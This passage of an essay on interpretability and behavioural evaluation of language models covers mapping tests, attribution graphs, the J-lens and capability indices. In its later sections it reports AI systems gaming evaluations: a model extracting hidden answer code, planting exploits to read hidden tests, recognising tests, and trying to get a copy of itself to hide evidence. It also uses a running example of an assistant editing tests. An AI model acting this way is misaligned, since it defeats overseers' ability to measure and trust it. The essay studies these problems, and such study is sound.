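The result of such a test depends on which mappings researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible mapping, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer of the network preserves all the information in the input, and that for any required output, some setting of each layer's activations produces it. The network must also have enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

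The network that adds three numbers shows why this is possible. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can identify the source input as 4, 5 and 7 and compute the subtotal, 9. After the exchange, the mapping can produce whatever activations will make the rest of the network output 12. The network passes the test even if it never calculated a subtotal, because the mapping calculated it instead.

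The proof shows only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find them by training, using a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs. With rotations and similar linear mappings, accuracy for the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible non-linear mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy for one algorithm, which began by copying the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. They attribute this to a mapping that was too small.

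They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, which stop just before the recipient's name. The algorithm chooses between the names by the order in which they appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but its match was almost perfect from the start. This is strong evidence that the mappings supplied the algorithm, since an untrained model has had no chance to learn one.

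Sutter and colleagues discuss three ways to restrict the mappings, one of which is to allow only linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and they followed the model's own performance more closely than non-linear mappings did. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings for this reason. The linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task.

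Restricting the test to linear mappings also assumes that networks store information linearly. In one study that Geiger and colleagues cite, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, and no linear mapping can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, but Sutter and colleagues thought there was already strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, a linear test could miss an algorithm that a model uses.

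Another option is to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, so that a simple mapping with a good score counts for more than a complicated one with a perfect score. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations, but never agreed on how much weight to give accuracy and complexity.

The third approach is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. The non-linear mappings did well on new sentences containing familiar names but failed when the names were new. This approach seems the most useful of the three because it revealed a false match without assuming anything about how the network stores information. A mapping meant to identify an assistant's desire to pass a test should likewise work on programs and error messages that were not used to train the mapping.

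Even a linear mapping can also make a feature appear to control behaviour that it cannot affect. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". The experiment adds a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. A mapping can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, which makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

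Suppose the extra neuron has the value −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction has the value −1 for both, since both are singular. A positive value on the verb direction produces "are". The two sentences are then at (−3, −1) and (3, −1). If the mapping exchanges only the part of the activations that lies along the diagonal between the two directions, it adds 3 to both coordinates of the first sentence. This moves the sentence to (0, 2), so its verb changes to "are". An algorithm in which women take plural verbs would pass the test, although the model does not implement such an algorithm.

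Sutter and colleagues trained linear mappings and found false matches of this sort in real models too, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful description has to match the network under intervention, but that a match alone doesn't show faithfulness. In the thought experiment, a researcher could expose the false match by changing the two components separately, because changing the extra neuron alone would leave the verb as it was. This check is harder in a real model, where most directions have some effect on the output and nobody knows beforehand which ones a mapping has combined.

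## Is the mechanistic description complete, and is there only one?

Sutter and colleagues could read every weight and still found false accounts of networks, so having the weights is different from knowing what they do. The full list of weights and operations leaves nothing out, but for the largest models it fills terabytes, and someone who read it all would still not know why the shipping assistant replaced 12.40 with 11.90. Interpretability researchers want a much shorter account, which has to leave things out, and several different short accounts may fit the same network.

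### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression. A long table of a pendulum's positions shrinks to one equation and a starting point, and anyone who has these can reproduce the table and extend it. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

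- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network that turns text into probabilities, and leaves out the software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: an experiment could show that it is wrong.

The third condition excludes explanations by purpose, so "The assistant edited the test to make it pass" is not a mechanistic explanation, even if it is true. The condition also excludes much of what researchers have found so far. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed that task badness affects cheating, but did not trace every step from the failed tests to the edit.

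Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. A pocket calculator's method gives the same answers as a network that adds modulo 59 but reaches them by different steps, so it is only a behaviourally faithful account of the network.

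Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalise, given enough time and good enough explanations. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make intelligible to a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true. They also restrict it to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave defining that class to later work, so nobody can yet test the conjecture as they state it. The small networks that do modular addition support it a little, since researchers eventually understood them, but those networks learned a task that people already understood.

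### Features and dictionaries

Single neurons are a poor starting point for a short explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual theory is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. "Price" is the direction (1, 0), "parcel" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "test" is (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons' activations are −1 and 1.74, the simplest reading is two units of "parcel". But three units of "parcel", one of "price" and one of "test" add up to the same activations. A sparse dictionary, which is a learned list of directions, favours the first reading because its training rewards describing each activation with as few directions as possible.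 Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method depends on theory. Anyone who uses it assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at once.

A circuit is a set of features or neurons together with the connections through which they produce an output. To find circuits in language models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate part of the first. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually has an MLP, which processes the information at each token. Their second network, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLPs using features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimised

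Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

where y is an MLP's real output, ŷ is the imitation, the sum runs over the layers, and λ determines how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. It makes mistakes, and they can build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version and draw an attribution graph from it:

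1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors it uses to rescale its activations.
2. They hold these recorded values fixed and substitute the transcoder's features for the MLPs.
3. At each token and layer they add an error term, which is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce of the MLP's real output.
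4. They draw a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and likely output. The arrow from one feature to another has a strength of a × w, where a is the first feature's activity and w is the weight of the connection. An activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a strength of 0.6.
5. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model correctly completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to features that promote the first letter of each word, and these led to one that promotes "DAG". The word "National" had little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which their method holds fixed and therefore does not explain.

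The corrected model always gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms make up any difference, much as the force of the wind did for Cartwright's banknote. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. That evidence has to come from interventions. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. The effects generally did, at least qualitatively, with some exceptions.

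### How much do these methods capture?

Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score, but a replacement that differs from the original on half of the harder ones is far from complete. Removing the weaker parts of a graph typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only "partially".

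Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases attribution graphs contain too many error terms to trace the important circuits. No arrows lead into an error term, so a circuit can't be traced back past one. The researchers also describe the graphs as execution traces, meaning that each shows what the model did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but someone has to compare many graphs to find out how it adds any two numbers.

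Attribution graphs can hide the general rule a model uses. Some researchers have evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoder breaks up the helix because its training rewards preserving information but not shape.

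A more recent method gives up on tracing every step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) published in July, looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. The researchers measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

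J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and h_final is the vector from which the model computes its next token. Multiplying an activation vector by J and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successive depths, although the model wrote only 49.

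Researchers can also use the method to intervene in a model's processing. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. On 50 prompts that required an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that the directions help to cause the answers, though many swaps failed. Some may have failed because the lens has one direction per token, and many concepts have no single-token name.

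These word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations, and typically only about 25 of them are active at once. But the share of variation a method captures is a poor guide to how much behaviour it explains. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues divided the activation pattern for a concept into the part that the word directions capture, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They then tried to change which item a model said it was thinking of. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the large part, even though they made both changes the same size.

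The method still misses much that matters. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so whatever it uses to write Spanish lies outside these directions. Removing the ten strongest word directions over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the multi-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

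Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if training had reinforced it until it became automatic. If an assistant edited tests out of habit, the lens might show no words that reveal it. At some points the lens also gives words that the researchers cannot interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they fail to recognise. Such unrecognised content could include the alien concepts that worry Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

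The 50%, the 70% and the 10% are shares of different things, so we can't combine them into one measure of progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. A mechanistic account could be complete enough for us to reduce test editing but much too coarse to guarantee that it never happens.

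### Many explanations of one small network

Completeness would be easier to judge if there were only one correct short account, but there may not be. For example, the XOR function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, can be computed in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried to find out how it did so.

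They first ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in all. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

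One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will call it an OR gate, because it is on when at least one input is 1. If she sets the threshold at 1.5, she will call it an AND gate. Both interpretations fit the activations, and each leads to a different account of the neurons that come next.

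The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

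These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Running a circuit alone shows that it could do the task, not that the full network relies on it. A network may also contain two working circuits, in which case both accounts are true but incomplete. Méloux and colleagues also allowed only interpretations in terms of logic gates. The invented neuron counts how many inputs are 1. That account reproduces all three of its activations, as explanatory faithfulness requires, while "AND" and "OR" each merge two of them. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may likewise be rough versions of a better one that was outside the search.

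Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, and one of their results suggests why. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model has far more to do than these networks but also far more neurons, so it is hard to say whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

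One response they discuss is to prefer the simplest circuit, but in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and a difference of one neuron seems a weak reason to reject a completely different account. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to show that any component it leaves out has no effect. This would rule out circuits that are merely capable of performing the task. Researchers could also test each explanation against many criteria at once, as neuroscientists do.

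The alternative is to accept several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which appear to describe different basic entities but make the same predictions. This approach is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop an assistant from editing tests. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the assistant was correcting a misprint, because two explanations that predict the same edits could disagree about that.

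Philosophers of science mostly defend a pluralism of accounts at different levels, which usually answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the kind of simplification the same, so their explanations compete. Behaviour could still reduce in principle to the weights, since every explanation concerns the same weights, but the competition between explanations does affect reduction in Nagel's sense. A bridge law linking a desire to a circuit needs a particular circuit, and if thousands fit equally well, the choice among them may depend more on the researcher than on the model.

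### Are language models too complex to take apart?

Some critics think the search for circuits was a mistake from the start. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares language models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. In such systems, huge numbers of weak interactions produce patterns that are easier to study at a higher level.

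The commentary mainly argues that a model's abilities, which depend on terabytes of weights, can't be compressed into the explanation researchers want, one short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation will therefore leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule works, and these are often the dangerous ones.

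The commentary also cites disappointing results from the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influence a model's output, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found neurons involved in one task, but those neurons worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a type of sparse dictionary, in 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

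Lindsey and colleagues were not replying to this commentary, but they agree with much of it. They too compare models to living things, and they expect to need a "patchwork" of tools and concepts at different levels, as biologists do. They credit behavioural experiments with many of the field's discoveries. But they argue that some questions are hard to settle from behaviour alone, such as whether a model plans ahead or only appears to. When Gurnee and colleagues intervened on Sonnet 4.5's activations to change the upcoming rhyme at the end of a line from "fight" to "light", the model also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". This is fairly direct evidence of planning, and it would have been hard to get without such an intervention.

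The compression argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is much weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. Biologists can explain how a drug blocks an enzyme without explaining the whole body. Subtracting a single direction sharply reduced Qwen's cheating on one task, so at least some useful explanations are short. Rare cases remain a serious problem, because whatever a transcoder misses ends up in the error terms, and nobody can assume it is harmless.

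The argument from the field's record was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on honesty or other principles whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one by editing the code. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for ethics-related words that had become more active raised the score back to 0.22. The developer ran these tests itself and used a language model as the grader, but the researchers did predict a practical result from a theory about the model's internals.

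AI Frontiers recommends working from the top down instead, with patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. Such patterns, including task badness and the J-lens directions, are still internal variables that cause outputs, so an account of them is still a mechanistic description, though coarser than a circuit-level one. The dispute is therefore mostly about which level of detail inside the model will be useful, and the critics give no reason to think that the same level must be useful for every behaviour.

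### Beyond the model

Even a perfect explanation of a model would not fully explain a deployed system. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, "Though models may think, only systems behave." For example, other software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. An attribution graph explains even less, because it covers a single token and takes the whole prompt as given.

Suppose the shipping assistant can save notes between sessions. On Monday it reads an outdated price list and writes a note that the charge in the test is wrong. On Tuesday it reads the note and changes the test. A complete trace of Tuesday's activations would show that the note led to the edit, but not why the note was there. Someone would need Monday's run and the history of the price list to explain that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a feature in such a system may be little more than a pointer to a process elsewhere.

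Written reasoning can move part of the work out of the activations in the same way. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions from Sonnet 4.5, the model did much better on mathematical word problems if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They think writing the steps down reduced the need to hold them internally. A researcher who looked only at the activations behind the final answer could miss most of the calculation, which would be in the written text.

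A mechanistic description could in principle cover the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the field's focus on models as a historical accident, and a harness is ordinary code that engineers can inspect. But a larger description needs more inputs from outside, such as websites and users, and nobody has a record of how these work. Systems with many agents add another difficulty, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to understanding a market by studying its traders one at a time. If several assistants bid against one another for delivery slots, the price may rise because each is responding to the others' last offers. The activations inside one assistant might explain its next bid, but to explain the price rise, a researcher would have to follow the bids between assistants.

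## Do behavioural measurements form a theory of their own?

A researcher who follows the bids between several assistants is recording behaviour. If earlier bids predict later ones well enough, she may never need to examine the assistants' activations. The same could be true of a single model's test results. Developers and outside testers publish thousands of benchmark scores. If a few of these determined the rest, the scores would form a closed description in the weaker sense, since they would predict one another.

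### Predicting scores from scores

The oldest regularities of this kind are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of computation its developers used to train it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each model. They then write

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b represents the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much computation would then add 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 to the score, which is about the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97). But k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the families, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.46. Better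 methods also raise b by about 0.3 a year. A scaling law is therefore most useful for models that share a training recipe. It also isn't closed, because it predicts behaviour from a fact about how developers made the model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no such fact. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculates it from benchmark scores alone, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

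expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is again the model's capability, but on a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

We can predict a model's behaviour on one benchmark from its score on a very different one, without using anything about its activations or aims. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, from the same series of puzzles as ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope α of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a new model scores 59% on WeirdML. The odds are 0.59/0.41 = 1.44, which has a natural logarithm of 0.36. Dividing by 0.08 puts the model about 4.5 points above the difficulty, at 150. On ARC-AGI, the exponent is then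 0.21 × 4.5 = 0.95, and the expected score is 72%.

The prediction is sensitive to errors, though. If the model had scored 55% on WeirdML, the formula would predict 63% on ARC-AGI, so a four-point difference becomes a nine-point one. Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

A third measure, the 50% time horizon, relates models to people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, the research non-profit that produced the paper, runs each model on software tasks with known human completion times, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In 2025 the horizon of the best models was about 110 minutes, and it had doubled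 roughly every seven months since 2019.

These measures agree with each other fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the horizon in minutes as

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula converts GPT-5's score of 2.65 into a horizon of about three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The formula's estimate for GPT-5 lies between METR's two. This may not be an independent test, because GPT-5 may have been used to fit the formula. Epoch AI also warns that benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models span a wide range of years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

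### New models and new tasks

A better test is to hide some scores and try to predict them. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Within groups of models with scores on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation between models. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. They also treated each of 27 models as newly released, predicting its other scores using only five of its scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points.

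This is the best evidence that some behavioural measurements predict others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points, so a typical prediction may be about as close as a second measurement would be. But half the predictions were less accurate than that, and all these benchmarks already had scores from earlier models.

Predicting results on a benchmark that no model has been tested on is much harder. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students tried to predict scores from written descriptions of the tests. Their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the overall mean every time. GPT-5 and another language model attempted the same kind of prediction, and their errors were slightly larger for newly introduced datasets than for established ones.

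Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts models' success on unfamiliar kinds of task. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, such as variations on one programming problem. They fitted curves with some families left out, then predicted the results on those families. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Dropping that assumption improved the predictions, and in the resulting curve, difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

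They also looked at what happened when a model attempted the same task several times. If only length mattered, all the attempts should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Grouping tasks by length therefore combines some that a model can do with others that it can't, like the group in the four-state chain whose members had different chances of staying in it. This makes a horizon a poor guide to whether a model will succeed on a particular task, though it is still a reasonable summary of many tasks.

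The effect of length also depends on the type of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge models' answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US labour market. Models gave an answer that needed no editing 60% of the time. From that level, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Longer tasks had measurably lower success rates in roughly half of the job families, and length made no clear difference in the rest. The researchers conclude that the relationship between length and success is "not portable across labor market domains". A horizon measured on software tasks would therefore be little help to a law firm deciding which documents to give a model.

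Predictions about future models depend on trends continuing. Ho and colleagues found that someone who had extended their trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A more recent forecast was further off. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a team using data up to April 2026 had predicted that the time horizon of models answering without any written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because so few of their tasks were difficult for Astra, but even the bottom of their wider range is 8 minutes. In both cases the scores contained no sign that the models were about to change, so past behaviour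 alone did not determine future behaviour.

### Scores that depend on the harness

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from two harnesses. Astra keeps only its notes with the standard harness, but keeps its reasoning with the provider's harness. The scores are part of a larger set because ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

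| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the provider's harness. Even with the standard harness, more effort doesn't always help, because Astra did worse with low effort than with none. Adding a fixed amount to the first column therefore wouldn't produce the second.

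Differences this large would affect a capability index. With no reasoning effort, changing the harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% without changing the model's weights. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the older ARC-AGI benchmark, this would correspond to about 19 points on Epoch's scale, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch's actual estimate would move less because it combines many benchmarks.

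The harness can also determine which tasks a model completes. OpenAI reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game with the official harness, but that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own. Such conditions are easily lost when results spread. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a big improvement.

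### What counts as a success?

Researchers can also get different results from the same runs. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

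METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

Part of the spread comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that its results were becoming more sensitive to how they are analysed. More long tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle whether extracting the hidden source code should count as completing the task.

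METR's reviewers cannot answer that question from the record of what the model typed alone. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. To apply this definition, reviewers have to know what the people who set the task would accept. METR flags suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then decide how to score them.

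This goes beyond recording outputs, but it doesn't always require an agent-level description. A chess arbiter can rule that a move is illegal without asking why the player made it, and a reviewer can likewise rule that a submission used forbidden information, whatever the model was trying to do. Purpose becomes relevant in borderline cases. If a model lists the files in a folder and one of them contains the answer, a reviewer may want to know whether the model was looking for the answer before calling the run a cheating attempt.

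### Tests that a model recognises

Every benchmark also relies on the assumption that a model will behave in use as it does in the test. This may be false if the model can tell testing from use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. In its report, METR doesn't say how often this happened or how much it affected the results.

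An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the shipping assistant edits tests in 2% of runs that it takes to be an evaluation and in 20% of the others. It takes 90% of benchmark tasks to be evaluations, but only 10% of real work. On the benchmark it will edit tests in

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

of runs. At the shipping company, the rate will be

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%.

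Running the benchmark a thousand more times would make the first number more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

Recognition also makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If the rate of detected cheating falls, we therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether a model cheats less or hides its cheating better.

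### Adding the missing conditions

Someone who believes in a science of behaviour could reply that scientists in every field have to state the conditions of their measurements. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, but boiling points are still meaningful because physicists state the pressure. Likewise, researchers can name the harness and the reasoning effort, say how they scored cheating, and record whether a model seemed to recognise the test.

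This is a good reply for the harness. Fixing a harness keeps a benchmark's conditions stable, roughly as Cartwright's shielding does for a machine. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one, so a user whose software resembles one of them knows which score to look at.

But physicists have an equation that gives the boiling point at pressures they have never tried. The twelve scores in the table have no such rule. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code, and Astra built a new set of software tools for each game. Nobody could have calculated its score there from the table. Until someone finds a rule that connects harnesses, researchers have to measure each important combination separately. Heisenberg would have called this a phenomenological theory, like Ptolemy's astronomy.

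Heisenberg admitted that no criterion shows in advance where a concept stops applying, but researchers can get some warning that a benchmark prediction is near the limit of where it applies, without reading the model's activations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach a trust probability and a 90% prediction interval to each predicted score. Both depend on how many scores they already have for that model and benchmark, whether similar models and benchmarks are available, how recent the data are, and how much several prediction methods disagree. The warning still relies on past scores, so it will be least reliable when developers do something new.

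The reply works less well for cheating. Testers can write a rule for each task, such as failing any run that opens the answer file, and a program could apply it without reference to motives. But someone has to think of the exploit first, and a new model may find another. The rules would grow into something like Fodor's list of payments. The forbidden acts belong together because they break the terms of the task. A behavioural description that includes those terms can treat cheating as a category, but it then depends on people's judgements about what is allowed as well as on what the model did.

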